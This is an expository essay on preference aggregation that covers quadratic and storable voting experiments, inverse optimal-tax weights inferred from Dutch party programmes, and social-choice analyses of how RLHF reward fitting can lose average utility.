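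Democrats replaced the polls that April with a survey in which members picked their top bills under their own names. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reported a five-way tie for first place among senators' choices of bills costing more than $200,000. Hansen had wanted to prevent ties like this.

### Four California propositions

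Storable votes are a simpler way to record intensity. Each person gets one vote on every question and one or more bonus votes to add wherever she likes. In the earlier example, Dana, Eli and Fay would each gain 1 from two of their town's three projects but lose 3 from the third. Under majority rule, the town builds every project, although all three voters would rather build none. With 11 tokens each under quadratic voting, they can cast one vote for each project they support and three against the one they oppose, since 1² + 1² + 3² = 11. Every project then fails by three votes to two. If they instead have storable votes and each adds a single bonus vote against the project they oppose, every project ties at two votes to two, so a slightly heavier bonus vote would stop all three.

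Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both methods on four propositions that campaigners had prepared for California's November 2016 ballot. These would have:

- allowed bilingual classes in public schools again
- required police to check the immigration status of offenders and report undocumented immigrants
- made teachers work five years instead of two before getting tenure
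- required a public vote on infrastructure projects costing over $2 billion

In May 2016 the researchers recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said how they would vote on each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four by importance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two methods. After exclusions, 306 people used storable votes and 313 used quadratic voting. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

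The quadratic version did not require voters to do arithmetic. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. This is close to letting each voter divide four tokens equally among their votes, with each vote's weight equal to the square root of its tokens. Three votes would then have a weight of about 1.15 each, two about 1.41 each, and one a weight of 2.

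All four results were the same under the new methods as under majority rule. The immigration proposition came closest to changing, failing by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. One election is weak evidence of how a rule usually performs, so Casella and Sanchez created 10,000 simulated electorates from each group by drawing participants at random, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They scored each rule on a scale where 0% is the expected result of tossing a coin on every proposition and 100% means that the side with more points always wins. The averages below cover four assumptions about how people use their votes, from their actual choices to theoretically ideal ones.

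| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule's score | 71% | 94% |
| New method's score | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |

With people's actual choices, storable votes captured 29% of the gains that majority rule had missed, and quadratic voting captured 64%. This gap does not establish that quadratic voting is better, because the groups differed by chance and majority rule had left much less to gain in one of them. When the researchers pooled the groups and simulated how people would vote, quadratic voting scored 97% on average, storable votes 94% and majority rule 89%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

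In simulations that used actual choices and in which a minority won at least once, the overall result was worse than under majority rule in 28% of cases for storable votes and 36% for quadratic voting. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, but judging by their own points, only 24% should have. A ballot like this may therefore exaggerate how much a voter's top issue matters to her compared with the others.

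The scoring also gave every participant 100 points, so someone whose life depended on two of the propositions counted for no more than someone mildly interested in all four. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that their points measure intensity only relative to the four propositions. The experiment is good evidence that these ballots can record a person's priorities, but it could not test whether they show that one person has more at stake than another.

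### What equal budgets hide

Suppose a voter has 25 tokens for two questions, with stakes of 3 and 4, and thinks her votes are equally likely to matter on each. She does best by using all her tokens to cast votes in proportion to her stakes. She therefore casts 3 votes on the first question and 4 on the second, which uses 3² + 4² = 25 tokens.

A second voter has stakes of 30 and 40. He would like to cast 30 and 40 votes, but they would cost 2,500 tokens. The best he can do is also to cast 3 and 4. In general, with a budget of B tokens, a voter multiplies each stake by

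√(B ÷ the sum of her squared stakes).

This factor is 1 for the first voter and 0.1 for the second, so it cancels the difference between them. The ballots show that both care a third more about the second question than the first, but not that one of them has ten times as much at stake.

This can change the result. Suppose the second voter supports two projects, and two neighbours, each with stakes of 3 and 4, oppose them. One project loses by six votes to three and the other by eight to four, although building both would raise aggregate utility by 70 − 14 = 56. With only one question on the ballot, everyone should spend all their tokens on it, so the method becomes ordinary majority rule.

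Casella and Sanchez note that token voting still maximises aggregate utility if the sum of squared stakes is similar for everyone, as it might be when there are very many questions. That seems unlikely for a budget that some residents depend on for housing, health care and schooling, while others need little from it. The alternative is to rescale everyone's utilities before adding them up, but then the equality between people is the researcher's assumption rather than something measured by the ballots.

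Tokens do correct for one kind of error. A voter who overestimates her chance of mattering by the same amount on every question still divides her tokens correctly, because the error cancels out. She misallocates them only if she misjudges one question relative to another. With three or more options, a quadratic ballot might also show something about how a voter values a middle option, which the Brexit rankings left undetermined. However, *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proves that voters can sometimes gain by giving another option more votes than their favourite, so these ballots may not record true preferences either.

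### Paying with money

With real money, the voter with stakes of 30 and 40 would buy ten times as many votes as the one with 3 and 4, if a pound mattered equally to both. If it does not, c differs between them. Suppose losing a pound reduces a poor voter's utility five times as much as a rich voter's. If the poor voter's stake is 30 and the rich voter's is 10, the poor voter buys 6 votes (30/5) for every 10 (10/1) the rich voter buys. The rich voter has more influence despite having a third of the stake. The votes people buy with money therefore reveal their willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on how much the result matters to them.

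Defenders reply that the quadratic price limits what wealth can buy, since ten times as many votes cost a hundred times as much. This makes it expensive to dominate an election, but the bias in the example remains, because the example already uses the quadratic price. The method can also share each person's payment equally among the other voters. Posner argues in *Quadratic voting* that minorities now often must resort to strikes, boycotts and protests, whereas vote buying would let them win on what matters most to them and partly compensate the majority. Tokens offer no such compensation, because a losing majority cannot spend them on anything but votes.

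*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes how some blockchain organisations weight votes by the square root of the tokens a person holds. If people can buy those tokens, the weights partly reflect wealth. The paper also covers Optimism, a blockchain project that used quadratic voting in its first round of rewards for past work, then switched to the mean and later the median of people's votes. A median ignores how far most votes lie above or below it, so the rounds that used it discarded much of the information about strength of preference.

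To compare how strongly people feel, we have to assume either that a pound is worth the same to everyone, if they vote with money, or that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, if they vote with equal budgets of tokens. Casella and Sanchez accept that comparing intensities between people "has no fully satisfactory answer", but they agree with the political scientist Robert Dahl that we can and must make intelligent guesses.

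### Collusion and control of the ballot

Under quadratic pricing, a group pays less when it spreads its votes among more people. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people casting one vote each pay 10 in total. Georgescu and colleagues also show how opponents can collude. Suppose five people intend to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, where negative numbers are votes against it. The net result is 3 and the total cost is 157. If they cancel their opposing votes, two of them can cast 2 and 1 and the others none. The net result is still 3, but the total cost falls to 5 and nobody pays more than before. However, the person who felt most strongly, and would have cast nine votes against the option, now appears indifferent.

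Quadratic funding has a similar problem. It sets a project's funding by adding up the square roots of its donations and squaring the total, so one donation of £100 produces £100, while a hundred donations of £1 produce £10,000. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports results from using modified versions of this formula on a crowdfunding platform, and shows how the same changes could apply to quadratic voting.

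Defenders rely on secret ballots, which prevent members of a group from proving that they kept their side of a deal. Georgescu and colleagues also cite a result by Weyl that only a large group can spoil the method's efficiency. For California, they suggest the square root of the number of voters as an example of the size needed, and think coordinating so many people would be difficult. For 16 million voters, that is 4,000 people, which a party or trade union could easily find, so secrecy seems the stronger defence. But secrecy is not available in Colorado's caucus of 41, because the court ruled that the public must be able to see how members vote. On the same formula, six or seven members would be enough there.

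Whoever sets the ballot could also weaken a group on one question by adding another that matters more to it. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding an option doesn't change how the existing ones compare if voters judge each option separately and leave their other votes unchanged. But people who have already spent all their tokens can't vote on a new option without taking votes from the others. Suppose the voter with stakes of 3 and 4 faces a third question on which her stake is 12. To make the best use of her 25 tokens, she would cut her votes on the original questions from 3 and 4 to about 1.2 and 1.5, and cast about 4.6 on the new one. A neighbour who doesn't care about the new question would still cast 3 and 4.

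Paying for votes with money avoids this problem as long as nobody runs short, but the organiser still chooses the questions. Matt Prewitt, RadicalxChange's president, told the Colorado Sun that quadratic voting is "an incremental improvement" on one person, one vote, not a magical system. That is a reasonable reply to people who compare it with an ideal, since someone has to write the questions for ordinary referendums too. But adding a question to an ordinary referendum doesn't leave anyone with fewer votes for the others.

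## Dutch party programmes: calculating the objective a tax plan would maximise

A tax plan covers people at every income, and each rate in it trades a loss to those who pay against a gain to the treasury. Economists can therefore work backwards from a plan to the composite objective it would maximise. The Netherlands suits this method because most parties submit exact proposals to the CPB, the state's economic forecasting bureau, before elections. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) used the proposals from 2002 to calculate how much each of four parties appeared to value an extra euro for people at different incomes.

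### Programmes with exact amounts

The CPB has analysed election programmes since 1986, and parties take part voluntarily. According to CPB's *Charted Choices 2022-2025*, one edition covered close to 2,000 measures. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) covers ten parties and uses the measures they submitted, not their published manifestos. A party can promise in its manifesto to help families, but its submission has to give the size of the subsidy, the income at which it runs out and the taxes that pay for it.

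Parties also see the estimated effects before they commit to a programme. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) describes how parties handed in their packages in August, received budget estimates in September and full economic results in October, and could make changes after each round. A party that keeps a measure with an unwelcome effect has therefore probably accepted that effect. In 2025 the CPB estimated that the programme of the VVD, a conservative-liberal party, would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. A VVD member of parliament replied, "We are making different choices" (DutchNews.nl, *VVD admits plans will boost poverty*, 2025). The party evidently thought its other aims were worth some extra poverty, but this doesn't show how much more it would have accepted.

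### What a top tax rate implies

Optimal-tax theory normally looks for the tax rates that best serve a given objective. The inverse optimal-tax method, which François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro pioneered around 2000, infers the objective from the rates. It assumes that a tax plan is the best possible by its designer's own standards. It then models how people's earnings respond to taxes, and solves for the weight, g, that the designer must place on an extra euro for someone at each income, relative to a euro in the treasury. A designer who gives top earners a weight of 0.25 would be willing to take a euro from them as long as the treasury gained at least 25 cents.

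Suppose a top rate of 60% applies to income above €100,000, and the people who pay it earn €200,000 on average. If the rate rises to 61% and they earn as much as before, they pay €1,000 more on average. But they now keep 39 cents of each extra euro instead of 40, a 2.5% drop, so they may work less or find other ways to report less income. Let e be the percentage by which their income falls when the share they keep falls by 1%. If e is 0.25, their average income falls by 0.625%, or €1,250. The treasury loses 60% of that, or €750, so it gains only €250 per person overall.

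The rise costs each top earner about €1,000. Earning less adds almost nothing to this cost, because the last euros they earned were barely worth the effort. If the author considered 60% the best rate, a small change in either direction must leave the objective unchanged, so 1,000g = 250 and g = 0.25.

For the general formula, let t be the top rate, z* the income at which it starts and z the average income of those who pay it. Raising t slightly costs each of them z − z* for each unit of the increase, and the treasury gains the same amount minus ezt/(1 − t). Setting the gain equal to g times the cost and dividing by z − z* gives

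g = 1 − a e t/(1 − t), where a = z/(z − z*).

In the example, a is 2. It is higher when the top tail of the income distribution is thinner, meaning that fewer people earn far more than the threshold.

If e is 0.4 instead of 0.25, the treasury loses €1,200 for every €1,000 it would otherwise have gained, and g is −0.2. Taken literally, a negative weight means that the party wants the rich to have less even when this leaves less money for everyone else. The weight changes sign when e is one-third. Calculating the weight therefore requires an assumption about behaviour as well as the tax rate and the incomes. If two parties had the same values but different beliefs about e, they would choose different top rates, and a researcher who used one value of e for both would conclude that their values differed.

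### Weights at other incomes

At lower incomes, the calculation uses marginal rates, the share of an extra euro that a person loses in tax and withdrawn benefits. A higher marginal rate at €15,000 raises money from everyone who earns more than that, but it only discourages people near €15,000 from earning more. It therefore raises a lot of revenue and discourages few people if few earn about €15,000 and many earn more. A government whose weights fell steadily with income would set high marginal rates at low incomes and let them decline towards the most common income, but Dutch rates rise over that range. A government would choose this pattern only if it especially valued money left with people in the middle.

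If people's responsiveness is the same at every income, and taxes affect neither the decision to have a job nor how much people want to earn as they become richer, the formula of Jacobs and colleagues for the weight at income z becomes

g = 1 + h e T′/(1 − T′) + e z T″/(1 − T′)².

T′ is the marginal rate at z and T″ is how quickly that rate rises with income. h is the percentage by which z times the number of people earning z changes when z rises by 1%. At the most common income, the number of people neither rises nor falls as income rises, so h is 1. With a constant marginal rate of 50% and an e of 0.25, the weight there is 1.25. In the top tail, h is −a, and with a constant top rate the formula reduces to the earlier one.

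### Four parties in 2002

Jacobs and colleagues studied the Socialist Party (SP), the Labour Party (PvdA), the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the VVD. They used the CPB's data on 29,229 employees, its tax calculator and its assumptions about behaviour, so their calculations relied on the same information the parties had in 2002. Their full model also included the decision whether to work at all, which made little difference. The average e was about 0.25 and a was 3.158.

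In the existing tax system, the weight rose with income up to the 25th percentile of earners, stayed roughly level until about the middle, and then fell to slightly below zero at the top. People without jobs had only a slightly higher weight than the working poor. All four parties' plans followed much the same pattern, with the highest weight on middle incomes. The two left-wing parties gave somewhat more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the two right-wing parties did, but the SP also widened the gap between the weight on middle incomes and the lower weight on the working poor.

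The appendix by Jacobs and colleagues measures how far each party departed from the existing system by dividing the variance of the party's changes to the weights by the variance of the existing weights. Because variance uses squared differences, it makes small changes look even smaller. The last column below uses square roots to express the typical change as an amount per euro.

| Party | Seats before and after the 2002 election | Variance of changes, relative to existing weights | Typical change in a weight |
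|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 5, 9 | 14% | 22 cents |
| PvdA | 45, 23 | 2.5% | 9 cents |
| CDA | 29, 43 | 5% | 13 cents |
| VVD | 38, 24 | 2% | 8 cents |

The existing weights typically differed from their average by about 60 cents. Compared with that spread, three of the parties stayed close to the existing system. But the SP's typical change was more than a third of the spread, a larger departure than it appears from the 14% figure.

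The parties also disagreed about capital taxes, which the calculation leaves out. Jacobs and colleagues looked only at labour income, because the Netherlands taxes income from capital separately. The capital tax entries in their appendix add up to a net €4.5 billion in extra revenue under the SP's plan, mostly from a new capital gains tax, and a net loss of €1.9 billion under the VVD's, mostly from abolishing local taxes on housing. Much of the dispute between left and right may therefore have been about wealth.

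The high weight on middle incomes persists when the researchers raise or lower all their assumed responses to taxes by half. They also call this result completely robust across household types, although their appendix reports an exception for second earners with children. The negative weight at the top is much less robust. It disappears when they assume weaker responses to taxes, and it never appears for households' main earners, whose incomes respond least.

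The SP also proposed a 72% rate on income above €213,358, which is beyond the range of the researchers' graphs. If we ignore consumption taxes, the simple formula gives these earners a weight of about −1 when e is 0.25, but zero when e is 0.12. So the party may have wanted to reduce very high incomes even at a large cost to the treasury, or it may have believed that 72% would raise the most money.

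### From "social welfare weights" to "political weights"

Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) called these numbers "social welfare weights" in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, an earlier version of the same study. In the published article, they use the same mathematics but call the numbers "political weights" when discussing the parties. They want to avoid suggesting that parties maximise a standard social welfare function, because their results show that parties don't. The weights may also reflect a party's attempts to win votes or get into government.

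The change from "social welfare weights" to "political weights" concedes a good deal. In the working paper, the researchers had already declined to say whether a party's motives were ideological, strategic or opportunistic, but "social welfare weights" still sounds like a judgement about whose welfare matters. "Political weights" means only that a party with these weights would have chosen this plan. However, the published title still refers to "social preferences", and the researchers suggest in the conclusion that governments could use such weights to compare gains between people in cost-benefit analysis. If middle incomes have a high weight because parties compete for middle-income votes, using the weights this way would build electoral strategy into decisions about roads and hospitals.

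A party can end up with such weights without anyone believing that middle earners deserve more. Suppose that one in ten middle earners and one in twenty poor people might switch parties, and that an extra euro is equally persuasive to everyone who might switch. A party that cared only about votes would give middle earners twice the weight of the poor, even if its leaders and all its voters thought the poor needed the money more.

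Jacobs and colleagues favour explanations of this kind. They cite models in which parties compete for the voter in the middle, and the economist George Stigler's account of "Director's law", under which the middle class forms a coalition that takes from both rich and poor. They suggest parties stay close to existing policy because they expect to govern with their rivals, or because organised interests block reform. A low weight on the working poor could also reflect a party's values. A party that thinks having a job is good for people in itself may keep marginal rates low for low earners to encourage them to work, and anyone using the method would mistake this for a lack of concern for them.

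The results fit the electoral explanation, but four plans from one election aren't enough to distinguish it from inertia. Each party started from the existing tax system, so a pattern in that system would appear in every plan that left most of it unchanged, whether or not any party wanted that pattern. The CPB has now analysed programmes for twelve elections, so researchers could check whether a group's weight rises when more of its members become swing voters.

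Some details of the plans are also hard to interpret as value judgements. The SP would have withdrawn a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000. This makes the weights rise and fall sharply around that income, as if the party cared much more about families just below the threshold than those just above it, when it probably just chose a round number. The CDA offered new income-dependent subsidies for health care and children, aimed at poorer families, yet its implied weight on the poor did not rise. Its plan raised marginal rates at low incomes, which increases that weight, but the rates then fell quickly as income rose, which cancelled the effect.

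Zoutman and colleagues give a more mundane explanation for the negative weight on the rich. In 2002, the CPB's published budget estimates left out changes in behaviour. In the example with an e of 0.4, the CPB would have estimated a gain of €1,000 per top earner when the treasury would have lost €200. A party that relied on those estimates could have set the rate too high without wishing the rich any harm. By 2023, the CPB was including direct changes in behaviour in its revenue estimates for tax measures. If this explanation is right, negative weights should be less common in recent programmes.

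### Other countries and the limits of a weight

Most other applications study a country's actual tax system instead of party plans. Jacobs and colleagues report that researchers found negative weights for top earners in France and Denmark. Top earners' weights have been not much below those of average earners in the United States since the Reagan administration, and were relatively high in Britain under Margaret Thatcher. Most people would expect these differences from those governments, which is some evidence that the method detects real differences in policy.

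The weights also depend on the distribution of income, so two countries with similarly shaped tax schedules can have very different implied weights. Marginal rates rise with income in the United States, as they do over much of the Dutch scale, but Nathaniel Hendren found that the American weights decline steadily with income. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the difference between the American and Dutch weights to the larger Dutch middle class.

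Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl studied US policy from 1979 to 2010 and thought the best explanation for their results might be that political bias had pulled policy away from what society wanted. That possibility undermines the inference from policy to social values, because the method assumes that policy is the best available for whatever objective its author has.

Even if a party did choose its plan carefully, the weights would not give its whole objective. They show only how much the party values an extra euro for different people at the incomes its plan produces. One party might always value an extra euro for a poor person at 1.2, while another might start at 1.2 but value it less as the poor become better off. Both could have the same weights under the present plan and still disagree about a large basic income. Unlike these weights, Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities gives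 a value to every plan.

Some sets of weights may not come from any objective. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) considers a libertarian view on which a person's weight rises with the tax they pay. These weights lead to comparisons of tax policies that no single ranking can fit, and the paper argues that this is generally true of weights that are not utilitarian in form. A researcher who calculates weights from one plan can't tell whether they belong to a consistent objective, because that depends on how the weights would change under other plans.

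### Whether voters share a party's weights

Averaging the parties' weights by vote share would not reliably give the public's weights, because each programme covers many issues and a vote for the VVD may have been about immigration or crime. The 2002 election is an extreme case. The populist party of Pim Fortuyn, who was murdered during the campaign, came second with 26 seats, but it had not submitted a tax plan to the CPB, so it has no weights to include. The PvdA lost almost half its seats and the VVD more than a third, although their tax plans would have changed the existing weights less than any others in the study. Voters probably did not leave those parties because they wanted a very different tax system.

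All four parties' tax plans gave middle earners the highest weight, so a voter who wanted the poor to have the highest weight could only choose the plan she disliked least. Even if everyone had voted for one of these parties based only on income tax, the result wouldn't show that the public valued middle earners most.

Averaging would also assume that a party's weights reflect what its supporters think. If parties design their plans to attract undecided voters, the weights reflect the people a party hopes to win over more than those who already support it. A socialist who always votes SP may have had less influence on the SP's tax plan than a middle earner who ended up voting for the CDA.

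The policy that follows an election is further still from any voter's objective, because Dutch parties have to govern in coalitions. The VVD and PvdA formed a government after the 2012 election, and 92% of the measures they agreed had appeared in one party's programme or the other's, although the negotiations changed the size of many of them. CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) examines the agreement that D66, a social-liberal party, reached with the VVD and CDA in 2026. In coalition talks, a party may give way on income tax to get what it wants on climate or defence. A researcher could calculate the weights that would make the agreed taxes optimal, but those weights might not match the values of any party that signed the agreement.

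## Language models trained on people's choices

Economists could only infer what objective a Dutch party's tax plan would maximise. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead build a numerical objective from people's choices and train the model to maximise it. A mistake in the objective therefore changes how the model behaves.

### From comparisons to a reward

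A language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a huge collection of text. Developers then improve its answers, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to fit a reward function, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

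The fitting step relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If someone's utilities for answers A and B are u(A) and u(B), the model gives the probability that she chooses A as

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Someone who values options A and B equally chooses A half the time, and the probability rises with A's advantage. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose the option with the higher utility to them. If A's utility is 0.1 higher than B's, a person chooses A 62% of the time when β is 5 and 99% when β is 50.

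Standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices, as if people had the same utilities and their choices differed only by chance. When people's utilities do differ, the fitting acts as a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this rule is essentially the Borda count. With enough comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the rewards rank answers by how likely each is to be preferred to one drawn at random from the answers people compared.

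The ranking therefore depends on which options are offered, as it did for the drinks at Dowding's reception. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 50% prefer A to C, and 65% prefer B to C. A wins 55% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52.5%, so A gets the highest reward. Adding a reworded version of C lowers A's average to 53.3% and raises B's to 56.7%, so B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce several wordings of one answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

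### What inconsistent choices reveal

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.6. B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. The Bradley-Terry model predicts these choices:

| β | A's supporters who choose A | B's supporters who choose A | All comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 5% | 39% |
| 50 | 99% | almost none | 60% |

When β is 5, A's supporters often choose B because they barely care, while B's supporters seldom choose A. B wins most comparisons and gets the higher reward. When β is 50, nearly everyone chooses their favourite every time, so the comparisons show only how many people are on each side, and A gets the higher reward, as it would in a majority vote. The comparisons therefore contain information about intensity only when people choose inconsistently.

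If choices were even less consistent, the result would follow average utility more closely but would be harder to detect. When β is 0.1, A wins about 49.5% of comparisons, and researchers would need roughly 50,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split.

In this example, A overtakes B only when β is above about 16. At that value, someone who valued one answer at 1 and another at 0 would choose the worse one about once in ten million comparisons. People make more mistakes than that, but their mistakes reveal how strongly they care only if they make more of them when they care less. If everyone follows their ranking exactly except for a careless click in one comparison out of a hundred, A wins 59.8% of comparisons, and the results don't reflect B's greater average utility.

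The method also assumes that β is the same for everyone. Doubling one person's utilities and halving her β would leave all her choice probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the comparisons whether she cares more than other people or is just more consistent. Assuming a common β makes utilities comparable between people, as equal token budgets did in quadratic voting. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems replace people's differing choices about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, which discards the information about intensity anyway.

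### How much average utility training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far RLHF can fall short when people disagree by calculating distortion, the worst-case ratio, for a trained model instead of a voting rule. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. Their bounds hold when the number of comparisons is very large, so the bounds measure the effect of information that is missing from the data even without sampling error.

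If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

For example, suppose about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When β is 4.6, the minority choose the special answer over another answer 99% of the time and the majority do so 39% of the time, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons among the other answers also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent among them. The data therefore can't be used to tell which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. With many possible answers, a method that has to guess will usually miss the special one and lose more than half of the achievable utility.

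Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with two alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. In their analysis it gives the same result as RLHF, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this depends on an implicit assumption. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In Arrow's example of disarmament, cold war and hot war, this method would choose each option a third of the time.

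The table shows how distortion grows when β is large. The last column applies when developers limit how far the trained model may depart from the original.

| Method | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

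Unlike the bounds for ordinary voting rules, these do not grow with the number of options, because choices made partly by chance contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If people choose their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, as Gölz and colleagues suppose in an example, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34. The corresponding limit for RLHF without a restriction on the model is the square of that, or about 5.5.

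Nash learning has a better guarantee because no permitted mixture, including the one with the highest average utility, wins more than half of its comparisons against the Nash solution. Converting this win rate into utilities loses a factor of D once, while the proof for RLHF loses it twice. Nash learning can still pick the worse answer. In the example with A and B, it also chooses A when β is 50. If everyone values their less preferred answer at 0, average utility is then 0.06 instead of 0.24.

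If each person makes only one choice and the choices split evenly between two answers, researchers cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps feel strongly. Asking each person more questions could help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in some models, and that the time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

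### Sampled pairs and the original model

Developers usually penalise a model for departing too far from its original behaviour. They choose the model's probabilities for each answer to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved from the originals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a model trained to the optimum gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ). In the example with a β of 50, A's fitted reward is 0.39 higher than B's. If the original model gave A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

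The penalty can also interact badly with the choice of pairs. The following numbers adapt a construction by Gölz and colleagues to a β of 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Comparisons won against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve E. D does slightly better against E than C does, so D gets a higher reward than C. Although 71% of people would choose C over D, few see that pair. The mistake is harmless if the model can learn to give E, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the original model almost never gives E, the penalty keeps E rare and the model learns to give D rather than C, even though C has more than six times the average utility.

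RLHF's distortion can even be unlimited if the two answers people compare are not selected independently of each other. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, faces this risk because it ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes the result for RLHF less alarming. It studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. When the two have the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

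### Different answers for different people

An election gives everyone the same president, but a chatbot can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this freedom to protect groups that a single mixture of answers might serve badly. Developers name the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several, such as parents and people over 60. The method learns one mixture for each combination of groups. With enough comparisons, it limits distortion to D within every group at once, even if each person makes only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

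Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person from them, so they could measure how much utility each method lost. All methods had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees at random. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving entirely at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left that group worse off than no learning, although it raised average utility for the whole population.

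The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. Their second test used ratings from a language model imitating people of different ages and backgrounds, which is weaker evidence about real users. The method also has a narrower use than readers might infer from the theorem, because a rule about political persuasion or dangerous information, unlike one person's choice of coffee, affects people who never use the chatbot.

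Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping several reward functions, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. The functions have weights that add up to 1. They are pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. For the 60–40 split, functions with a total weight of 0.6 would score A higher and the rest would score B higher. The researchers prove that a small number of functions can come close to matching people's choices on average, and that leaving out extreme functions reduces accuracy only slightly.

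These functions may not correspond to actual groups. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D, the share who prefer both A and C could be anything from 20% to 60%. The calibrated functions also match how many people prefer each answer, not how strongly they prefer it, so their benefit depends on how developers use them. Developers could train a model on each function and then show users several answers, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the example where people value their less preferred answer at 0, always giving B yields an average utility of 0.24, picking at random yields 0.13, and letting people choose yields 0.30.

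Picking at random resembles the random ballot that Zeckhauser described. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a similar lottery as its main example of a method under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

### Answers unlike any that people compared

The calculations so far mostly assume that people have compared all the relevant answers. A language model can write far more answers than anyone could compare, so the reward function has to estimate scores for the rest from features they share with the compared answers. Relying on shared features can cause serious errors even on answers that people did compare. As a crude example, suppose the reward could depend only on length. If people chose the longer answer in most comparisons, the fitted reward would rise with length. It would then score a rambling answer above a short one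 that everyone preferred. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward functions built from a weighted sum of features can fail in this way.

Maximising the reward makes such errors more harmful, because training favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and their estimated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.2 points too high. If errors are larger for unfamiliar answers, the highest score will probably belong to one of those. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch, in which developers fit the reward to the original model's answers but then use it to score answers from a model that training has changed.

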